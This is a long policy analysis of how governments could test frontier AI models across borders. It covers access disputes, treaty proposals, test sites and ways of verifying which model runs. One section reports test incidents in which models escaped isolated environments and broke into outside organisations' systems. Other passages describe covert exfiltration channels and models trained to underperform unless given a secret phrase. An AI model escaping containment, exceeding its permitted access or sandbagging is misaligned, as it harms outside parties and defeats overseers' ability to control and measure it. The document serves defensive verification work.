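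On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had helped lead the August framework. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

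According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump gave a more political reason, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models (Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026).

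Neither company publicly defended or criticised the request. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have the model.

It is unclear when the White House first made its request. Kommersant dates the request to late September and says Anthropic restricted access afterwards, but Kelly had reported the restriction two weeks before the request became public. Officials may have asked privately earlier, which would fit the claim of a standing policy. Or Anthropic may have acted without being asked, perhaps with June's export controls in mind.

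On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the British government was by then preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

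The American security argument has some force. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed, and each extra organisation that holds the model adds a chance of a leak. But Britain runs much of the same software, so the delay would deny it the head start that the United States wanted for itself. The security case for holding a model back is also strongest for the models that British testers have most reason to examine.

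Britain's loss of access was more serious for models that were not on general sale. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it as any customer can, though too late to affect the launch and without a version that has reduced safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so the institute had no other way to get it.

The episode shows how easily access that depends on permission can end. The White House used no statute or formal order and, as far as is known, only asked. Both companies had seen in June that the same government could take a model off the market within hours, so they had good reason to comply. The reversal allows developers to share their models with Britain but doesn't oblige them to, so British access is no more secure than before. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, as the EU in effect has. But a company could then delay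 its British launch, and American export controls could still keep the model in the United States.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments' current talks on AI date from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first made no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

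President Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September, China and the United States announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November on the risks and benefits of AI, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

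Neither measure, as announced, lets one country test, observe or inspect the other's models. The closest they come is a planned discussion of how to assess advanced models before deployment. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover this topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two countries could compare their assessment methods without either seeing the other's models.

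A week later the talks had still not taken place. EconoTimes noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. By early December neither government appeared to have published any outcome of the November talks.

A July 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment argued for modest goals of this kind. It called binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now and proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards and shares selected lessons. It described methods of testing for dangerous abilities as among the most valuable things to share. In August, IFP, a Washington think tank, went further and recommended that the dialogue also prepare ways for each side to verify what the other does, in case the two governments later want an agreement.

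### Three ways to divide the work

If the two countries wanted to rely on tests of each other's models, they would have to decide who runs the tests. The developer's own government could run them while foreigners observe. National institutes could either test models from each other's countries or accept each other's results. Or an international agency could run the tests.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who abroad handles the model | What other countries take on trust |
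|---|---|---|---|
| Host tests, others observe | The developer's government | Nobody | That the model is the real one and the questions are hard enough |
| Institutes test each other's models | A foreign institute | That institute | That the developer has supplied its most capable version |
| Institutes accept each other's results | The developer's government | Nobody | Nearly everything about the test |
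| International agency tests | The agency's staff | The agency | That the developer has supplied the right model and the staff are honest and discreet |

**The host tests while others observe.** The most detailed proposal for this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

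The home country would carry out each supervised run, but only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site. Either side could refuse. The inspectors would check that the training code used only methods from an approved list, and they could not take away data or storage devices.

The draft treaty applies this arrangement to training, and the arrangement would have to change considerably to cover the tests that governments run now. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. The treaty would ban training another model on that scale, so inspectors would never have a new one to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

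Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set conditions for training models above a computing threshold. National public institutes would test each model during development, with grey-box or white-box access, and governments would have to halt work on any model their institutes judged too dangerous. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

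Each institute would probably test its own country's models, and the others would recognise the results, because an institute may be able to get deep access and security clearance only for models developed at home. Britain's institute went further in 2024 by testing American models itself. Accepting another institute's results requires less access but much more trust. Even friendly institutes got different scores when they tested the same open model, and a government that wanted its own company's model to pass could lower the score by writing poor prompts.

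Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that five institutions in China share the work that a single institute does elsewhere. They add that an international body might be better placed to carry out inspections because it could reduce suspicion between states.

**An international agency does the testing.** MIRI's draft treaty also includes a version of this. A new Coalition Technical Body could ask for copies of any model trained in the supervised range, including the finished one, and the treaty provides for evaluating them. If the results were worrying, the body could order a pause in training. Handing over copies would give the weights to an organisation outside the developer's country, which the other arrangements mostly avoid.

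The agency would have limited independence. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would appoint its head, and either country could veto the agency's decisions. Under the articles on the council and on training as written, the United States could therefore veto an order to pause an American training run. Chinese inspectors would have a stronger check because they could refuse to approve the run beforehand. Other countries, including Britain, would at first have no vote on the council.

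Scholefield and colleagues also review a proposal that gives an international body the lighter role of certifying that countries enforce common standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The body might never need to handle a model, but its certificates would be only as reliable as each country's own testing.

The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, on 24 November. The paper examines how governments can turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that another country can check. For instance, "this model is safe" is too vague to check, while "this model scored below 40% on these questions" is specific enough. The paper discusses three approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which it treats as complementary. Shih,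 Song and colleagues don't settle on one arrangement, and say that finding one both countries accept will take more research and testing.

The first arrangement looks the most realistic for rivals, because the weights stay in the country that made them. But it also gives observers the least access while requiring them to prove the most. Allies can give each other more access, as Britain and the United States already have, as long as neither government withdraws its permission.

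### Objections from espionage and sovereignty

The main objection to all of these schemes is that inspectors can be spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with their treaty could leak sensitive information. Besides the ban on removing data, they would supervise and log access to training data. At the most sensitive sites, they would rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

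That last concession might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. It would also make the checks lightest where a government could most easily hide forbidden work. Scher and colleagues recognise that having different rules for different sites could weaken support for the agreement, but they prefer that to a treaty that military agencies would reject.

Cryptography offers a more ambitious answer. One country runs an agreed program on its secret data, then gives the other the result and a proof that it ran the right program on the right data. The second country learns only the result. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use such methods to check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. On the Chinese side, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, supports rigorous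 evaluation before release and notes that cryptography can prove an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data.

A proof of this kind covers only the model that a country chooses to put forward, so it cannot rule out a stronger one elsewhere. To rule that out, a country would need to know where its rival's large computers are and what they are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, finds that governments could check compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides had verified. The report bases this finding on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but somebody would still have to build and install the equipment.

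Sovereignty is a separate objection, and better technology would not remove it. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a model in the United States. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States would gain the same power in China, and that neither country could be outvoted on the council. They also point out that American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors. This example shows that companies can operate under constant inspection, but it does little to answer the sovereignty objection because those inspectors work for the American government.

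The dispute with Britain suggests that Washington would find this hard to accept. The White House objected to a close ally testing American models before US agencies had done so, and it would presumably object far more to Chinese inspectors with a veto. But China could open its own laboratories in exchange, whereas Britain had few comparable models to offer. Whether that would be enough depends on how much Washington fears what Chinese developers might build.

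Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. A first agreement might leave out foreign testing altogether, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions, the one kind that required intrusive inspection, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A similar AI agreement would cover what each side can see from outside, such as large data centres and their power supplies, and leave each government to test its own models.

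## Where the model runs during a test

Most outside testers send their questions to the model over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. A government can also send its staff to the developer's site or, as in the invented example, have the weights brought to a site of its own. Two governments that distrust each other might prefer a building that neither controls alone.

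| Arrangement | What moves | Who holds the keys to the weights | Tests it suits | Who could steal what | The model copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Questions and answers | Developer | Black-box and some deeper tests | The developer could keep the questions; a hacker could use the connection | No extra copy exists |
| Testers at the developer's site | People and questions | Developer | All levels of access | The developer could keep the questions; a tester could smuggle out data | No copy leaves the site |
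| Weights at a government facility | The weights | The government, at least while the model runs | All levels, with classified questions | The host's staff could copy the weights | The government has to delete or return it |
| Jointly controlled site | Weights and questions | Both sides together | Whatever both sides approve | Whichever side defeats the shared controls could take either | Both sides watch its destruction |

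### Remote queries to the developer's servers

In a remote test, the evaluator's computer sends a prompt to the developer's servers, which store the model's weights, run the model and return its answer. Tests of agents also need a practice network, which the evaluator builds for the agent to attack and which can be in a different building from the weights. The developer's servers send each command the model writes to this network, where the evaluator's software runs it.

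Developers can give testers more than question-and-answer access over such a link. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that withhold the weights but let testers switch off filters, train the model further on their own examples or read some of its internal values. Testers therefore have no copy to delete when the test ends. To limit abuse, the developer can give each tester a temporary account that expires automatically, restrict it to what the job requires and log what the tester does.

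The connection is the weak point. Tlaie and Farrell warn of careless evaluators, foreign intelligence services, and attackers who could work out secrets from a machine's power use and timing.

One of their remedies is to limit the speed of the connection. A line of one megabit per second can still carry about 20,000 words every second, which is plenty for most question sets. Over the 30 days that the June order allows, it could carry at most 324 gigabytes, about a sixth of the two-terabyte model in the invented example.

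Remote testing does little to protect the questions, since they all go to the developer's machines. The evaluator also has to trust that the right model is answering. Even an honest developer may have changed the model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a 20-day test that the company releases something quite different from what was tested. The White House seems to have accepted that models will change during development. It agreed that companies could keep comparing model variants during that time without interference, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

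### Testers at the developer's site

Testers can also travel to the company and work on its machines, so that the weights stay where they are. The testers can then in principle have full white-box access, since only their notes and scores need to leave the building. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions from other industries, such as background checks, escorts, rooms for reading documents on site and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' own devices.

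Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format. The developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data, and testers have fewer ways to extract them than they would over a remote link. But Tlaie and Farrell judged the format unfeasible in 2025 because there was no international inspectorate and states were wary of foreign visitors. They want governments to create an inspectorate. Until one exists, they propose inviting foreign evaluators to visit, with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and using technical safeguards to make remote testing safer.

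The legal obstacle applies mainly to foreign testers. A government doesn't need a treaty to test a model from a company in its own country. US nuclear experts had begun testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting almost a year before Tlaie and Farrell published.

Remote testing doesn't avoid the political obstacle either. The White House's objection to British testing in September 2026 was that US agencies should test the models first, and this objection would have applied wherever they ran.

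Tlaie and Farrell's ranking also gives most weight to the developer's secrets. The developer's site is a poor choice for a government with classified questions, because the questions would have to go onto the company's machine. The company could build cleared rooms and hire cleared staff, as defence contractors do, but the government would still be trusting the company's equipment with its questions. This is a good reason to run the model where the government keeps the questions.

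### Weights moved to a government facility

The best-documented classified test is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. They then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

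Anthropic drew on its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. This suggests the model may have run in a commercial cloud cleared for secret work, though Axios does not say who owned the computers. If it did, both the agency and Anthropic had to trust a third party to host the model.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, but in August 2025 it described a classifier that came out of the work, which separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA had written a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were cleared to read and that did not reveal the agency's secrets. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, though in real use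 it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory involved using a model, not testing it. In January 2025 the laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed to install an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer. In May, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August o3 was running on a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could use it.

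Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the purpose is national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. In its announcement, the laboratory mentions earlier work with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the models' reasoning, but does not describe Venado as a place for testing them. The case therefore shows that a developer will let a closed model's weights leave its premises, but it offers little evidence of how a government would evaluate such a model.

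Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, gives an idea of the equipment a host needs. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips, each with roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory. Just loading the model in the invented example would fill the memory of about 20 of them. Putting a machine on a classified network can also take it away from other users. When Los Alamos moved Venado, it cut off several research projects that were using it, and the laboratory planned two new supercomputers partly for that reason.

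Little is public about how CAISI tests in classified environments. NIST wrote in May 2026 that the centre's agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, which is stronger than NIST's wording. NIST named no site and did not say whether model weights would be moved or how many of the centre's 40 or more evaluations had been classified. The Energy Department belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, so its laboratories could plausibly host the tests, though this is a guess.

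The June order is no more specific. It lets developers give the government "access" under conditions that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model. An agency could meet those conditions with either a remote connection or a copy of the weights. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would make decisions and how a developer could appeal. Their questions, as reported by Campus Technology, did not include where the models would run.

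In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department to develop facilities for classified tests of the nuclear risks of AI models, and to prepare the technical and legal means of moving companies' models to those facilities quickly and securely. At that point, at least, the government expected some model weights to go to the tester.

### Who holds the keys, and what happens to the copy

A developer can keep some control over weights it sends to a government site. It can encrypt them before sending them and have its own staff enter the decryption key when the test begins. After the test, it can destroy the key, which makes any encrypted files left at the site useless.

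This protection has a gap during the test, because ordinary chips can run the model only after the machine has decrypted the weights into memory. Whoever administers the machine could then copy them. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this. Without them, the developer depends on the host's guards and honesty for as long as the model runs.

Deletion has a similar weakness. The host can destroy the drives while the developer's staff watch, but neither this nor an inspection of the room can prove that no other copy exists. A developer therefore has to prevent copying during the test, for instance by sealing the machine's ports and searching people as they leave.

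Deletion matters most for a model with reduced safeguards. Some hosts may want to keep the models they receive. The NSA, for example, has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The June order allows for restrictions on use, but neither the order nor NIST's announcement mentions returning or deleting a model. Los Alamos was a different case because the laboratory wanted the model for ongoing use.

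Deleting the model too soon, however, could make it harder for others to repeat the test. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version of a model, even after a newer one replaces it. If a government destroys its copy and the score is later disputed, only the developer can supply the model for a second run. The evaluator could keep a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, to check that the developer has supplied the same model. This seems a better compromise than leaving the weights in a government safe.

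### A jointly controlled or neutral site

A site under joint control exists only as an idea. The model weights and test questions would both go to a building where neither side could act alone. For example, each side could hold half of the decryption key and post its own guards at the door. The two sides would agree on the tests beforehand. Following up a surprising result would be hard because both sides would have to approve each new test.

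Both sides would need to trust the building before sending anything to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of a nuclear facility and visits during construction to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes. The paper suggests similar checks to stop governments from hiding computers in AI data centres. Inspectors could make similar visits to a joint test site to look for a concealed cable or a second machine.

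The sites best suited to a classified test are among the worst for foreign observers. The places already equipped to handle test questions about nuclear weapons are weapons laboratories and similar sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping data centres that are open to inspection away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might pick up unrelated secrets. A joint site would therefore probably have to use unclassified questions, at least at first.

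Inspections can expose sensitive information even at a civilian data centre. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who came only to confirm a site's computing power could learn what security systems protect it. A new building that held only the test machines would reveal less, particularly if neither country used the same locks and alarms elsewhere.

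Putting the site in a third country would make it look more neutral, but it would also involve another government that has its own spies. Delivering American model weights there could count as an export, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can restrict an export quickly.

Judging by the history of nuclear inspections, this would take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of the largest data centres as a late step in building an international AI agency. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. It also expects hostility between the United States and China, and fear of Chinese espionage, to obstruct progress. A single test building would require less access than inspections of working data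 centres, since each country could choose which model to bring and keep everything else at home. The same hostility and fear of espionage would still apply to that model.

### Why the site must also contain the model

People might steal the model or the test questions, and the model itself might act on real computer systems outside the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all reported that models under test had done this.

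On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in total. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the break-ins.

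Those models were working in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they could reach the internet without escaping from the environment. The newest of the three models involved stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had the same problem at Irregular, where one of them attacked a real website.

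Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, the company found a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The British institute had deliberately left its connection open so that the agents could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July and continued until the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

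The institute acknowledged that it had relied on general security monitoring, and that a system built to monitor the test as it ran could have intervened sooner. The runs were also not fully separate, since one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

Stronger security for the model weights would not have prevented any of these incidents. In Anthropic's and the institute's cases, the damage or attempted damage came from what the model did with the connections it had, not from theft of the model. Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats to remote testing omits the model itself, which a list of that kind written after 2026 would need to include.

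#### What isolation requires

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The company admitted that it had largely been relying on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. The new rules add several more:

- **No internet by default.** The test environment may connect only to the servers that run the model, and the access keys stay outside the environment.
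- **Checks before each evaluation.** Testers confirm that the environment is closed. They also have the model itself look for ways out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment.
- **Tasks that have a solution.** Agents that cannot finish a task as intended tend to look for another way. The British institute had also given some of its agents faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules.
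- **Clear limits.** The prompt has to tell the model what it must not touch. Telling it that it has no internet access is not enough, and in the earlier cases this was also false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted area.

The British institute drew similar lessons and now requires a reason for each decision to give a test internet access. It is also building finer controls over what agents can reach.

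These rules leave one connection open, because a remote test needs a link to the developer's servers. A government facility that holds the weights can cut that link too, as Los Alamos does by keeping its computers off the wider internet. This is a strong reason, unrelated to protecting the questions, to move the weights to such a facility when a test involves hacking.

Cutting a building off from the internet protects systems outside the building from the model, but not those inside. A model that escaped its test environment at Los Alamos could end up on a network with some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, so the test machines also need to be separate from the laboratory's other computers. A weapons laboratory has more to lose than Anthropic, which already runs its own cyber tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

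Isolation also makes a test less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download software, so a model that can do neither may appear weaker than it is. Testers can stock the site with tools and reference material in advance, but they have to guess what the model will need. The institute and Anthropic both still allow internet access in unclassified tests when there is a good enough case for it. Classified tests can't allow it, because a connection that let the agent download a tool could also leak the test questions.

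## Checking what runs on the test computers

Isolating a test site does not give outsiders a reason to believe a report of what happened inside it. In the invented example, country B's observers suspect that country A will load a weaker model, and A suspects that someone will steal the weights. Researchers want to address both suspicions with a monitored cluster, a group of AI computers that keep records of their jobs and data traffic for another party to check. The records must show whether the right model is running, whether the computers are doing only the agreed jobs, and whether any data is leaving.

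The most detailed designs date from mid-2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, July 2026), a working paper for MIRI, includes such a gateway in a complete checking system for rival states. Both papers mainly concern large data centres that serve customers. A test cluster is far smaller and has a short list of permitted jobs, which makes much of the checking easier.

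### Is it the right model?

A hash, the kind of digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, is a code often 256 bits long. Changing one weight in a trillion changes the code completely, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A developer can therefore commit to one file before a test by giving observers the hash of its weights, without revealing the weights. When the test begins, somebody hashes the file on the test machine and compares the two codes. After the release, somebody can do the same on the machines that serve customers.

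Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but a dishonest host could hash the genuine file and then run a different one, so the check needs evidence of what the processor loaded. One option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for the chip to sign the hash, which is a form of attestation. Without such hardware security, the comparison is easier to fake. Another option is to regenerate some of the answers with the committed weights and check whether they match.

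The developer also has to commit to the right file. The same report suggests repeating part of the training run and checking that it produces the committed weights. This would show where the model came from, but not that it was the company's best.

#### When the tested and released models differ

A rule requiring identical hashes would exclude many honest developers, because their models often change between testing and release. A reduced-safeguard model has different weights from the public one if the developer trained it further to remove refusals, but may have the same weights if the developer only switched off separate filters. Storing the released weights with fewer bits each to save memory also changes the hash.

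A version record deals with this better than a single hash. Each entry would contain the hashes of the old and new versions and a description of the change. Observers could then check whether the released model descends from the tested one through a few declared changes. For a reduced-safeguard model, the record would have to branch, with the testers' copy and the public one sharing a parent version. A machine that both sides trust could repeat the short training run that separates the branches and check that it produces the declared result.

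Software developers already keep records like this, but securing one against a hostile state means securing all the hardware and software that writes it. A small change to the weights can also greatly change what the model does, as the removal of refusals shows, so the parties would have to agree in advance which changes require a new test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

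#### Recognising a model from its answers

Observers who cannot inspect the machine might try to identify the model from what it writes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, review several ways of doing this, each with a different weakness:

- Statistical tests compare many answers with those of a reference copy. They can show that two systems behave alike overall, but they do not verify any single answer. A host could send a handful of awkward questions to another model.
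- Fingerprinting records some of the model's internal values as it runs, and a checker recomputes them from the finished text. A match shows that the text is consistent with the model. The host could still have written the text some other way and calculated the fingerprint afterwards.
- Fixed-seed checks repeat the random choices as well. A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) with the help of random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The same weights and seed should nearly always give the same token. One such method could tell almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a host had compressed the model to four bits per weight.

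All three checks need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and in the invented example B's observers may not have one. So the checks would have to run on a machine that holds A's weights and sends B only the result.

#### A genuine model that underperforms

None of these checks can show that the results reflect the model's full ability. A developer could train a model to fail at chemistry unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The model's hash would match at every stage, and a re-run would reproduce the wrong answers. A model might also underperform without its developer intending it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

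It suggests intelligence gathering as a partial remedy. If a country is using AI far more capable than the model it submitted, the effects may be visible in its economy or armed forces. But AI research and cyber operations are easier to hide, and hacking is one of the abilities governments most want to measure.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

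### Recording what crosses the boundary

Knowing which model is loaded leaves open what else the computers are doing. A host could run the agreed test in the morning and train a secret model in the afternoon. The gateway makes this less useful by controlling the exits, since a hidden job achieves little if its results cannot get out. Cankaya and colleagues set out the process roughly as follows:

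1. The host routes every cable between the cluster and the outside world through the gateway, preferably at a point where the traffic is not encrypted.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can normally choose freely, such as port numbers. Both sides supply the random replacements. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the outcome.
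3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which stops a sender from signalling through the gaps between them.
4. It hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends the observers only the hashes.
5. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent to the observers. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that nothing else is going out.
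6. The host stores the traffic and keeps a list of which job each group of packets belongs to.

The second step matters because even small choices left to a sender can carry a lot of data. A sender that opens 1,000 connections a second and chooses between two port numbers each time can transmit about 10 megabytes a day, enough to send the 500 questions in the invented example more than six times.

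The fifth step avoids the need for a chip that both countries trust. In the working paper, Cankaya considers such a chip close to impossible between rivals. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that even an electron microscope would have trouble finding the change. A simple optical splitter is made of fused glass fibres, so light entering one fibre leaves through two. It contains no electronics, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope.

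Hashes of very short messages can reveal their contents. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can produce only 200,000 one-token messages, so an observer could hash them all and find the one that matches. This matters for multiple-choice tests, where the model may write a single letter. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. Including unpredictable details in the message, such as the exact time, would also help.

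#### What exists so far

The gateway exists as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for the 100-gigabit connections common at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packets at around 100 gigabits per second, but for a setting where everyone trusts the device. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to copy and time-stamp their traffic, and Deutsche Börse used 60 such devices in Frankfurt.

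Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For a centre with 100,000 chips, they estimate that the host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, assuming a very wasteful format in which every token travels in its own packet. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a centre.

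A test cluster needs much less speed. A one-megabit line would be plenty for most question sets, and even the simulation is 39 times faster than that. Speed is therefore a minor problem for government testing. The bigger problem is that nobody has built the complete device and had skilled attackers try to defeat it, which Cankaya and colleagues say still has to happen.

### Re-running the jobs

Observers pick some of the hashes at random, and the host has to account for them by bringing the traffic behind them into a sealed room in its own building. The working paper recommends at least three separate sets of computers there: one trusted by the host, one by the observers and one by a third party. Each set rebuilds the job from the stored traffic, checks it against the hash and runs it again. The sets then compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts match.

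If the host cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the host has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because either a lie about the job or a technical fault could cause it. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement calls for an investigation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to tell cheating from a fault, because otherwise a host that cheats can always blame the equipment, and an honest host may be accused of cheating because of a flipped bit.

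In a commercial data centre, somebody would also have to judge whether each job was allowed, for example whether a customer's chemistry question was innocent. A test cluster mostly avoids this problem because the parties can agree on the model's hash and the questions in advance and treat any other job as a violation.

#### Getting the same result twice

Checking a job by re-running it works best if honest runs always give exactly the same result. AI chips round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. Checkers have therefore usually accepted near matches, which means some cheating could go undetected.

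Differences between repeated runs of the same model are mostly predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs on Nvidia chips with standard software agreed to the last bit as long as the chip type, weights, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together stayed the same. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the host can record it with one extra number per step. Different cards of the same type gave identical results.

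Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a checker does not need the same hardware as the host. In one test on part of a small model, the program reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

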